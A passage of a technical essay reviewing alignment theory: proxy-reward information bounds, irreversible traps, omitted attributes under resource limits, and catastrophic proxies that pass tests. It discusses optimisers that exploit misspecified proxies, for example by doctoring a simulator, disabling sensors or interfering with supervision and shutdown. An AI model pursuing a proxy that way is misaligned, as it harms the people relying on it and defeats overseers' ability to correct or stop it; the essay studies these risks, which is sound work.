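Minecraft meets this condition as long as the agent breaks one block at a time. It would no longer do so if the human player had packed the city with explosives and wired them to a switch. People often build controls like that switch because they make it possible to do a lot with little effort. One command can erase a database, and one valve can drain a tank. An agent with access to such controls can do great damage without being competent.

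A designer can partly control this by choosing which actions are available. The coding agent can only propose changes to the software, so it has far less influence over the grid than it would with direct control of the circuit breakers.

### People and systems that absorb mistakes

Small errors can also be harmless because something corrects them or limits their effects. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2021) describes a formal version of this for power grids, the "n−1" rule, which operators at the French grid company RTE often follow. They simulate the grid with one element out of service and try to ensure it would stay secure if any single element failed. On a grid that satisfies the rule, a random agent that disconnects one line causes no blackout.

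The protection may not extend to a second mistake. One simplified model of the Californian grid has 186 lines. The rule covers the loss of any one line, but it doesn't guarantee that the grid will keep working after the loss of any of the 17,205 possible pairs. An agent that keeps disconnecting lines at random will soon have two out of service, unless someone reconnects the first in time. How much a system can absorb depends on how quickly errors occur as well as how large they are.

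Automatic safeguards can even spread a failure. When a line carries too much current, the grid disconnects it to keep it from melting, since replacing it can take several weeks and several million euros, according to Lerousseau. But the remaining lines then have less total capacity and are more likely to overload, so one disconnection can lead to others.

In the coding example, the people who review the agent's proposed changes catch its mistakes. A reviewer can easily reject gibberish, but a million copies of the agent could submit more of it than any team can read. If the company responded by approving changes automatically, the agent would be much less safe even though it was no more capable.

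### Environments where ignorance is dangerous

A moving car violates nearly all these conditions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a car on a winding road, where taking no action at any point leads to a crash. One method for stopping agents from causing unnecessary changes penalises an agent only for effects that inaction would have avoided. An agent that spilled coffee in the car would escape the penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. It would be better to compare the agent with one that follows the road, but that kind of default is hard to define for every task.

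Engineers call a system unstable if small deviations grow unless something corrects them. If a deviation grows by 10 percent every second, an error of one millimetre reaches almost 14 metres after 100 seconds. Random pushes don't help, because they are as likely to add to the error as to reduce it. A rule that pushes against the error would keep the system steady, provided the pushes are about the right size and the designer knows which way they act. A designer who has to guess the direction will make things worse half the time, even though the missing information may be as little as one bit. In a system like this, more capability makes the agent safer.

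An environment where every uninformed policy crashes the car does not formally refute the March 2026 paper's assumption that uninformed behaviour is safe. Contemporary value is then the value of a crash, and the safety threshold can't be higher than that, so an ordinary crash no longer counts as catastrophic. If contemporary value falls below the floor, the theorem doesn't apply to the car at all. Either way, "safe" no longer has its everyday meaning. Baseline value handles the case better if the alternative to deploying the agent is a human driver, because an uninformed agent then falls far below the baseline.

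### Exploration and traps

An ignorant agent may also have to act to learn, and some of its mistakes may be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a minimal example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know beforehand which is which. An agent that picks at random ends up in Hell half the time, and no learning algorithm can guarantee anything better without further assumptions.

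In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a much more general result. Their agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can follow any probabilities that a computer can calculate, and it never restarts. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as any agent could inside the trap.

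The theorem also requires that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no sequence of actions whose value approaches the maximum. Under these assumptions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if a recognisable kind of opportunity keeps recurring in which some fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second case incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

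The proof first shows that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries a plan only five times. Some other environment matches everything the agent has seen but grants maximal reward for ever after the sixth try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at five, and the same argument applies to any other number of tries. Each try of a destructive plan succeeds with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about 0.005 percent.

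The theorem is about a curious agent, but the second step of its proof also applies to an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random forever. Such an agent will also carry out every finite plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunities keep recurring. With 20 options and a ten-step plan, its chance per opportunity is about ε × 10⁻¹³, which is tiny but not zero. If an irreversible catastrophe remains within reach indefinitely, random behaviour can be safe only for a limited time. That time may be longer than anyone needs, but the theorem gives no estimate of it.

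The standard of optimality is arguably unreasonable, because it requires the agent to take seriously a world in which the sixth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and sensibly not testing it. They also describe an agent that weighs risks by probability and stops exploring. It can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the risky action fails at step 100, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103, and the expected value of another try is less than 0.46. The agent then sensibly stops trying,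 even though it may miss the higher reward forever.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and let a mentor do the exploring. Their agent hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be someone who won't cause the disaster the designer is worried about.

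Plaut and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. Their agent asks the mentor what to do when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Both its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the rate at which it asks approach zero. Progress can be very slow when situations differ in many ways. When describing a situation takes ten numbers, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps, so even a million steps only about halve it. Meanwhile, the agent avoids the traps because it relies on the mentor's knowledge of where they are.

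## Why a strong optimiser needs so much information to be safe

The agent in the March 2026 theorem already knows exactly how its environment works, so it needs no mentor. But it doesn't know what the designer wants, and it can learn this only from a proxy reward that the designer wrote beforehand. The theorem gives a lower limit on how much information this proxy must contain for the agent's average performance to reach the safety threshold.

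### The theorem and its conditions

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about. The designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, so the theorem uses expected attainability, an average over the possible environments. Let α be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

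I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂. On the right, D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with heads probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2, where V̄ is primordial value and σ̄ is its standard deviation.

The result holds under four conditions. One is that the agent knows the probability of every outcome under every policy and chooses a policy that exactly maximises the expected proxy reward. A separate theorem in the same paper covers agents that only partly maximise the proxy.

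The designer must also fix the proxy before the agent starts work and leave it unchanged afterwards. The proxy can reflect anything about the true reward, but it carries no further information about the environment.

The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed, meaning each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Learning that one outcome is good then doesn't help predict the reward of any other, even one that differs only by a single character in a log file.

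Finally, the true reward must be independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent can attain, so knowing the whole set would not help anyone infer what the designer wants. The condition does not restrict which policy leads to which member of the set. Policies that come naturally to a designer, such as doing nothing, can therefore lead to good outcomes far more often than chance would suggest, which is how contemporary value can be high while primordial value is low. A maximiser does not benefit from this connection between natural policies and good outcomes, because it will adopt any policy, however unnatural, that leads to the outcome it scores highest.

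### A case simple enough to work by hand

The simplified case with two infinite lists, one of policies and one of outcomes, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that 1 percent of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0, that 90 percent of policies are safe, and that the threshold is 0.5. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The agent, unlike the designer, knows which outcomes are attainable, and it brings about the one with the highest proxy reward.

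The proof begins by redescribing this environment. Every outcome gets a random label between 1 and 1,000,000, and then one winning label is drawn. The attainable outcomes are those with the winning label. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest, so the environment is unchanged.

Each label has a top outcome, the outcome with that label that the proxy scores highest. If label 7 wins, the agent brings about label 7's top outcome. The designer wrote the proxy without knowing the winning label, so the agent's chance of a safe outcome equals the expected share of top outcomes that are safe. To meet the threshold, the proxy must give a safe top outcome to at least half of the million labels on average.

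An uninformed proxy would give each label a favourite that is safe 1 percent of the time. Suppose a better proxy raises this chance to v for some label. The information that the choice of favourite carries about the rewards under that label is a mutual information, and therefore a KL divergence. Ignoring everything except whether the favourite is safe can only reduce a KL divergence, and it leaves a comparison between two coins, one with probability v and the other with probability 0.01. The proxy therefore needs at least D(v ‖ 0.01) bits for that label. For v = 0.5 this is

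0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

The rewards under different labels are independent, so the bits for each label add up. The designer can't save bits by concentrating on some labels and neglecting others. Making the favourite certain to be safe for half the labels takes 6.64 bits for each of those labels, or an average of 3.32 bits over all labels. Giving every label an even chance of a safe favourite takes only 2.33 bits per label, which for a million labels comes to about 2.33 million bits, or 290 kilobytes.

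The general formula gives a smaller bound for the same case. Adding half the standard deviation raises the second coin's probability from 0.01 to about 0.06 and lowers the bound to 1.08 million bits, or 135 kilobytes. The extra term handles negative rewards, which this case doesn't have, so the larger bound is valid.

Mutual information here is close to the length of an actual message. A fixed-length message conveying the designer's preferences must have at least as many bits as the bound, 2.33 million. If the length can depend on the preferences, the average can be at most about 23 bits below that.

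### How much a smaller budget buys

The same calculation in reverse gives the best possible chance of a safe outcome for a given amount of information:

| Information in the proxy | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) | 6.6% |
| 0.86 million bits (108 kilobytes) | 25% |
| 2.33 million bits (291 kilobytes) | 50% |
| 5.51 million bits (689 kilobytes) | 90% |
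| 6.64 million bits (830 kilobytes) | 100% |

An agent whose proxy carries too little information falls short of the threshold on average, but it may still reach a safe outcome in a particular case. An agent that exactly meets the threshold of 0.5 reaches an unsafe outcome half the time. These figures come from the numbers assumed at the start. Nobody has measured the share of safe outcomes or the attainability for a real system, so the theorem does not give the probability that a real system will cause a catastrophe.

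The 90 percent figure for safe policies determines contemporary value, which only limits how high the threshold can be. The figure does not enter the calculation, so a threshold of 0.5 would still require 2.33 million bits if 60 percent or 99 percent of policies were safe.

In this case the bound is also fairly close to an amount that would be enough. Suppose the designer goes down the list of outcomes until they have found 700,000 safe ones, and writes a proxy that rewards only those. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is

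1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^700,000 ≈ 50.3 percent,

and whenever one is, the agent brings about a safe outcome. Recording which outcomes are safe takes about 8.1 bits for each safe one, so the whole proxy needs about 5.7 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes.

This designer would have more trouble finding safe outcomes than storing them. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, they would have to judge about 70 million outcomes to find 700,000 safe ones. The theorem's bound covers only the bits the designer conveys, not the work of finding out what those bits should be, so a small bound doesn't make the task easy.

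### The general proof and the meaning of its two factors

The general proof uses a ranking instead of labels. It first replaces the proxy with the best possible estimate of the true reward given the proxy. This adds no information, and the agent performs at least as well as before, so a bound for best estimates applies to every proxy.

By attainability, if α is one in a million, no outcome can receive more than a millionth of the agent's probability on average, however high the proxy ranks it. At best, the agent spreads its probability evenly over the top million outcomes in the proxy's ranking, so its expected true reward can't exceed the average true reward of those outcomes.

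To meet the threshold, the top million must have an average true reward of at least V†. With an uninformed ranking, their average would be near V̄, so raising it takes information for each of them. Adding up that information over the million gives the formula.

If a fraction ε of outcomes is safe, identifying one safe outcome takes log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 6.64 bits for 1 percent. When ε is small and V̄ + σ̄/2 is about the same size, the divergence in the formula is roughly V† times log₂(1/ε). For the example, this approximation gives 3.32 bits, compared with the exact 2.33. The error is always less than one bit, so it hardly matters when safe outcomes are very rare.

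The factor 1/α is roughly the number of fallback outcomes the designer has to supply. Most safe outcomes will be unattainable, and the designer doesn't know which. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, an agent working down a list of them will try a million on average before it finds one it can attain.

The fallbacks are necessary only because the designer has to specify the objective before the agent finds out what is attainable. If the agent could find that out first, it could describe one attainable outcome at a time and ask the designer whether it was safe. With 1 percent of attainable outcomes safe, it would need about 100 yes-or-no answers on average, and the factor of a million would disappear. This would work only if the agent described the outcomes honestly and the designer could recognise a bad one from its description. The March 2026 paper recommends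 updating the proxy during deployment partly because a proxy that doesn't have to be right from the start can initially contain less information.

### From kilobytes to millions of terabytes

Bounds of 290 kilobytes and 0.7 megabytes are too small to be worrying, since the larger is about the size of a photograph. But the paper's informal estimate for the coding agent on the energy grid is perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. Describing a single outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

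This estimate multiplies two guesses, and the first is of the wrong quantity. The formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not directly on how long their descriptions are. If 1 percent of all terabyte-long logs were safe, the designer and the agent could agree on a random ordering of the logs, and the designer could then identify the first safe one in a few bits. For this to take a full terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, safe logs would have to be so rare that almost every bit in the log had to be right. That is implausible for a power grid, because the order in which requests arrive and the wording of code comments will rarely decide whether there is a blackout.

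A more modest assumption is that safety depends on 10,000 independent conditions, each of which half of all outcomes satisfy. Identifying a safe outcome then takes 10,000 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 and the version of the bound for non-negative rewards, the divergence is about 5,000 bits. A million fallbacks bring the total to about 625 megabytes, and a billion bring it to 625 gigabytes. Writing a correct specification of that length would be daunting, but even 625 gigabytes is more than a million times smaller than a million terabytes.

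The number of fallbacks is just as sensitive to how outcomes are described. Suppose the log also records 20 coin flips that the agent can't influence. The flips have 1,048,576 possible results, so no policy can produce any particular log with a probability above about one in a million. The bound for these logs is therefore at least a million times the divergence, even though nobody cares how the coins land. With 30 flips the factor is about a billion, and with 1,000 it is about 10³⁰¹, far larger than the paper's estimate.

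The flips have this effect because the theorem assumes that every distinct outcome has a separately drawn reward. Changing one flip in a log would therefore make it a new outcome, which the designer has said nothing about. An enormous bound is evidence of a hard problem only if the outcomes differ in ways that matter to the designer.

### Groups of outcomes with the same reward

The paper's second theorem relaxes this assumption and keeps the other conditions. It supposes that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and that the rewards of different groups are independent draws from one distribution. Learning the reward of one outcome therefore reveals the reward of every outcome in its group, but gives no information about other groups.

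The bound has the same form, but α is now the highest expected attainability of any group. A group's attainability is the probability that the policy best at reaching the group ends up anywhere in it. The proof treats each group as a single outcome and applies the first theorem.

This removes the coin flips by putting all the logs that differ only in the flips into one group. An agent that can control everything else will reach that group however the coins land. If it can always do so, α is 1 and the bound in the numerical example falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

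The authors still think this kind of generalisation is unlikely to solve the designer's problem. They consider a deterministic environment, where each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and suggest that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. A group is then exactly as hard to attain as any one of its members, so if the factor was a billion for single outcomes, it is still a billion for groups.

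The conclusion follows from that extreme version, but the assumption is much stronger than it sounds. In a deterministic environment the coin flips have fixed results, which the designer happens not to know. Exactly one log in each group of 1,048,576 has the right results. The logs are all equally likely to be attainable from the designer's point of view, yet they certainly don't stand or fall together, and the group is always attainable. Being equally attainable on average is compatible with very different bounds, as the numerical example shows when each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance:

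| Which outcomes in a group are attainable | Chance that the group is attainable | Bound for a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them or none | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| Each independently, 1,000 per group | About 1 in 1,000 | About 2,330 bits |
| Each independently, 1 million per group | About 63% | 3.7 bits |
| Always exactly one of a million | 100% | 2.33 bits |

Real outcomes probably combine several of these patterns. If the grid's transformers are too old to survive a hard winter, all the futures in which the original equipment survives are out of reach together, as the authors suppose. The timing of requests and the contents of routine logs are more like the coin flips.

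Some broad groups of futures are also easy to attain. One contains all the futures in which the grid runs much as it did last year. In the paper's example, an idle agent produces such a future, so the group's attainability is close to 1. If these futures count as one group, 1/α is also close to 1, and the theorem requires very little information.

One could defend the paper against this objection by noting that the second theorem assumes the designer and the agent already agree on the groups, and does not count the information needed to describe them. "The grid runs much as it did last year" is a short phrase for a person, but a strong optimiser needs a version that excludes a doctored simulator, disabled sensors and everything else the phrase was meant to exclude. Drawing the boundaries of the groups is a serious difficulty and may account for much of the difficulty of specification, but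 neither theorem measures it.

### Preferences with more structure

Real preferences also generalise between groups. Someone who dislikes a blackout in one city will usually dislike a similar blackout in the next, and a longer one more. The March 2026 paper lists the lack of such generalisation in its first theorem as a limitation and leaves a fuller treatment to future work.

A perfect proxy can need far less information when the true reward has a simple structure. In the toy grid that Marklund and colleagues use to define catastrophe, the true reward depends only on the positions of two cells, S⁺ and S⁻, each of which could be any of 2,304. Specifying both takes 2 × log₂(2,304), or about 22.3 bits, so a perfect proxy fits into three bytes. The agent has five actions, so there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible sequences of 100 actions. If the reward for each sequence were independently good or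 bad with even odds, a perfect proxy would need about 8 × 10⁶⁹ bits.

Even a very incomplete proxy can be useful on this grid. If we divide the grid into 64 blocks of 6 × 6 cells, we need 6 bits to tell the agent which block contains S⁺. With only this information, the agent can walk to the middle of the block and stay there, earning an expected reward of about 0.77 per step once it arrives, compared with 0.41 at the starting cell. Neighbouring cells have similar rewards, so an approximate destination is nearly as good as the exact one.

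The toy example with two special cells illustrates a general limit, though it proves little about human values, which are surely more complicated. A proxy can't carry more information about the true reward than the true reward contains, and this is at most about the length of the shortest message that would specify it. Astronomical bounds are therefore possible only if even the shortest description of the designer's preferences is astronomically long. Independent rewards guarantee this, because every outcome adds its own bits.

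The limit raises a problem for the estimate of millions of terabytes. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer with sufficient time could in principle specify their own preferences. A person who typed ten characters a second for a hundred years without a break would produce about 32 gigabytes. If that were enough for a full specification, no valid bound could exceed 32 gigabytes in any environment. "Sufficient time" could mean far more than a lifetime, but the estimate would then depend on the claim that human values can't be compressed, and the theorem provides no argument for that. People routinely judge situations they have never met before, which suggests that their preferences have a good deal of reusable structure.

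This objection weakens the numerical estimate more than the concern behind it. A few gigabytes of accurate information about what someone wants, in a form that holds up under extreme optimisation, may still be far more than designers know how to supply.

### When the world already reflects what people want

The result also depends heavily on the condition that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. Suppose that in the numerical example safe outcomes were 99 times as likely to be attainable as unsafe ones. Only 1 percent of all outcomes would be safe, but half of the attainable ones would be. An agent that maximised a random proxy would then reach a safe outcome half the time, meeting the threshold of 0.5 without any information about the designer's wishes. Primordial value would be 0.5 instead of 0.01, so the bound would be trivial at that threshold.

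Some dependence of this kind is likely because the world already contains information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues stress this when they define orthogonal value, citing work by Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state of the world. Every attainable future starts from the present state, so the set of attainable futures usually contains some of that information too.

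The toy grid violates the independence condition for this reason, and the violation can help the agent. Suppose a proxy reveals the positions of S⁺, the cell to seek, and S⁻, the cell to avoid, but not which is which, and rewards the agent equally for being near either. This proxy carries 21.3 of the 22.3 bits. If the agent started from a random cell, it would be equally likely to settle at either, and its expected true reward would be zero. But human activity has already brought the world close to S⁺, and with the paper's parameters S⁺ is the nearer cell about 19 times in 20. The discount factor gives the agent a reason to prefer the nearer cell, so the starting position supplies most of the missing bit and the agent usually goes to S⁺.

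It is less clear how much this helps with a very capable agent. The dependence should be strongest for outcomes close to those that people have already arranged, such as a working grid. A superintelligent agent could also reach outcomes that nobody has considered, and past human effort gives little reason to think that those are mostly good. Independence may be a reasonable approximation if such outcomes make up nearly all of what the agent can attain, but a poor one if the agent's proxy happens to favour familiar states. Whether the approximation is reasonable therefore depends on both the environment and the proxy, and the theorem takes the answer as given.

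### Enough information, but about the wrong outcomes

Meeting the bound doesn't make a proxy safe. Mutual information counts every bit equally, whether or not it affects what the agent does. In the case with two infinite lists, a designer could use gigabytes to record correctly which outcomes in some part of the list are unsafe, and leave the top of the ranking to chance. The proxy would carry far more than 2.33 million bits, but the agent would still reach a safe outcome only about one time in a hundred.

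Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine how accurate a proxy can be and still lead to the worst outcome. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and both human values and the agent's values assign each state a number from 0 to 1. Researchers deploy the agent if its values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives human value down to the lowest value of any state, however the agent optimises it.

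If no state is perfect by human standards, and people are not indifferent between all states, a catastrophic proxy can pass this check whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The proxy can be correct about every state except the worst one. If it gives that state a value of 1, a strong optimiser will choose it.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four states. People value the state where both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states where one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state where both turn and crash at 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash is wrong about only one state, but an agent that maximises it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million states. A proxy could be right about all but one of them, and so contain almost all the information about human values, yet still be catastrophic.

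The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one, since otherwise the optimiser might choose a perfect state. If human values have at least three levels and 100,000 of a million states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about 100,001 states. This agrees with the March 2026 theorem in one respect, which is that a designer can convey less information when good outcomes are common.

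Catastrophic proxies can exist even in models with more structure. Cross and colleagues also model a continuous world, where the check ignores differences below a set tolerance, and find that such proxies exist however strict the check is. They then model human values as depending on a finite set of attributes, and give a condition under which a proxy that responds to every attribute can still be catastrophic.

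All of these results describe the worst proxy that could pass the check. They don't give the odds that training would produce it, whereas the March 2026 theorem averages over the proxies that a design process yields. A single error in a million states is disastrous only if it ranks a terrible state above all others, and an error that undervalues a mediocre state doesn't change the optimiser's choice. How often training produces the dangerous kind of error depends on the training process, and we can't work it out by counting bits or wrong states.

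## Other proofs that stronger optimisation does more harm

The information bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, which is rarely true of real preferences. Other researchers have found a contrast between weak and strong optimisation without that assumption. Their proofs rely on competition for scarce resources, on the gaps in any test of a proxy, or on the number of futures an agent can choose from.

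### Leaving out something that competes for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designer can't list every attribute, so the proxy covers only some of them. The agent changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, and eventually maximises the proxy.

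In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) works through a case with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. If the agent uses the spare resources before it takes anything from beauty, the world passes through these states:

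| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty gone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best possible total is 6.64, with 3.32 of each attribute. An agent gets most of the possible gain if it stops once it has used the spare resources. If it keeps going, it makes worse and worse trades, until it gives up the last unit of beauty for only 0.08 of happiness.

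Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. For example, if the proxy includes happiness but omits beauty, no state with any beauty left can maximise it, because the agent could always give up a little more beauty and use the freed resources to increase happiness.

The damage depends on how low that value is. In the example, happiness can never exceed 4.32, whatever the agent sacrifices. If beauty could fall to −10, full optimisation would bring the total to about −5.7, and a lower minimum for beauty would reduce the total further, without limit.

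Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such unlimited losses under every incomplete proxy. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. To prove sufficiency, they take the state with the highest proxy score in this set. If the floor is low enough, the agent can still raise the score by trading a little of an omitted attribute for a little of a mentioned one. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below the chosen level.

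Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition, but it fails if the trades never start to lower true utility. For example, suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Giving up a unit of x for a unit of y always raises true utility, so an agent that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility.

### Does the model show that weak optimisation is safe?

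An agent that does nothing is harmless in this model, because only the agent changes the world. But an agent that takes just a few steps can do serious harm. Destroying a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness raises the proxy, and nothing in the basic model prevents the agent from doing that first. The gentle start in the table comes from the assumption that the agent uses spare resources before it takes anything from beauty.

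Strong optimisation isn't always harmful either. Neth points out that if the world starts with 2 of each attribute, its utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the agent removes all the beauty. The compactness condition holds in this case, but the loss is limited because beauty can't fall below a minimum. He also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although an agent can plainly do harm even when utility has such a limit.

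He proposes a replacement that he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, the condition holds if the world starts with some beauty and a total above 4.25. It holds for a start of 3 and 3, but not for 2 and 2.

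Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the earlier theorem already shows that omitted attributes end at their minimum. But it clarifies the practical question of whether people would accept a world with none of what the proxy leaves out in exchange for as much as possible of the rest. Like the safety of inaction, Actual Balance also requires the present state to be fairly good.

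Neither condition alone establishes a catastrophe as Marklund and colleagues define it. The fall from 6 to 4.25 is a loss relative to the baseline, but the example has no orthogonal value for judging how severe that loss is. The theorems also describe the long run and give no rate at which the damage accumulates.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to keep every omitted attribute constant. With beauty fixed at 3, the agent can raise happiness only to 3.58, and every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This prevents the agent from sacrificing beauty for happiness, but it requires an agent that can avoid affecting things its designer never listed.

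Their other remedy is to let the designer check the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Without a further assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the agent off immediately, because it might do great damage before the first check. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as its gains in the proxy require.

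The designer then picks the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources used. Suppose the world has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. A small increase in beauty takes a quarter of the resources needed for the same increase in happiness, so beauty is four times as sensitive and should be the proxy. An efficient agent that raises beauty from 2 to 3 gives up only 0.42 units of happiness, and the total rises from 6 to 6.58.

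Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that near any starting state where utility is strictly more sensitive to the chosen attributes than to the rest, the gain from increasing the chosen attributes outweighs the loss from the others. Farther away, the sensitivities change and the designer has to choose again. In the example, if the designer never does, the agent passes the best point at 3.32 of each and eventually removes all the happiness.

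The guarantee therefore depends on the agent's speed. If beauty grows by one unit a month, the designer has about 40 days before the total peaks and two months before it falls back to 6. With an agent ten times as fast, those periods shrink to four and six days. This remedy can still work with a more capable agent, but only if supervision keeps pace and the agent doesn't interfere with it.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes while the agent holds everything else constant. Under the paper's smoothness and curvature assumptions, this makes the world converge to the best feasible state.

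Neth doubts that designers could follow this procedure. They would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests instead that they stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to judge if the harm appears late or has several possible causes. Designers who notice the harm must also be able to switch the agent off at that point.

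### A catastrophic proxy that passes the test

Cross and colleagues show, with the example of a railway junction, that in a finite world a proxy can be right about every state but one and still lead to the worst outcome. Testing the proxy against human judgements over the whole range of possible states may therefore not be enough, even if it helps a designer avoid omissions. Their model of optimisation can also be used to follow what happens as an agent gets stronger.

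An optimiser, in their definition, starts from some probability distribution p over states and has a power k. At k = 0 it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of the agent's proxy g never falls, and probability concentrates on the states that g scores highest. A common example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives state x the probability

p(x)e^{kg(x)} / Σ p(y)e^{kg(y)},

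where the sum runs over all states y.

Suppose there are a million states, all equally likely at the start. One is a disaster that people value at 0. They value half of the others at 0.9 and half at 0.5. The proxy is right about every state except the disaster, to which it assigns 1. The formula then gives:

| Optimising power k | Chance of the disaster | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.70 |
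| 10 | 1 in 187,000 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 150 | 87% | 0.12 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Weak optimisation is harmless here because the disaster is rare, and moderate optimisation helps because the proxy is accurate for nearly every state. The later collapse can't be predicted from the average outcome at k = 50. The disaster becomes as likely as all the good states together at k ≈ 131, which is ln(500,000)/0.1, where 0.1 is how much higher the disaster scores than the good states on the proxy. If that gap were 0.01, this would happen at k ≈ 1,312.

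Weak optimisers can still be dangerous. At the railway junction, an agent that sets the two switches at random causes a crash one time in four. The theorems also allow any starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, including one that makes a disaster likely from the outset.

Cross and colleagues' most general existence result for tested proxies is a theorem for a continuous world. A state is a point in a cube with n dimensions, and values vary continuously from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if, for states sampled from some probability density, the chance of an error larger than α is below β. The theorem shows that for every human value function, however small α and β are, some proxy passes the test and is catastrophic. Every optimiser that maximises this proxy eventually drives human value to its minimum.

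The proof builds such a proxy from the human value function f. It first clips the highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance α, so that no state has a proxy value of 1. It then adds a spike that reaches 1 at a disastrous state, where f is 0. A second spike drops to 0 at another state, which keeps the proxy on the required scale. Both spikes are narrow enough that the chance of sampling them is below β. The disastrous state is then the proxy's only maximum, so a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

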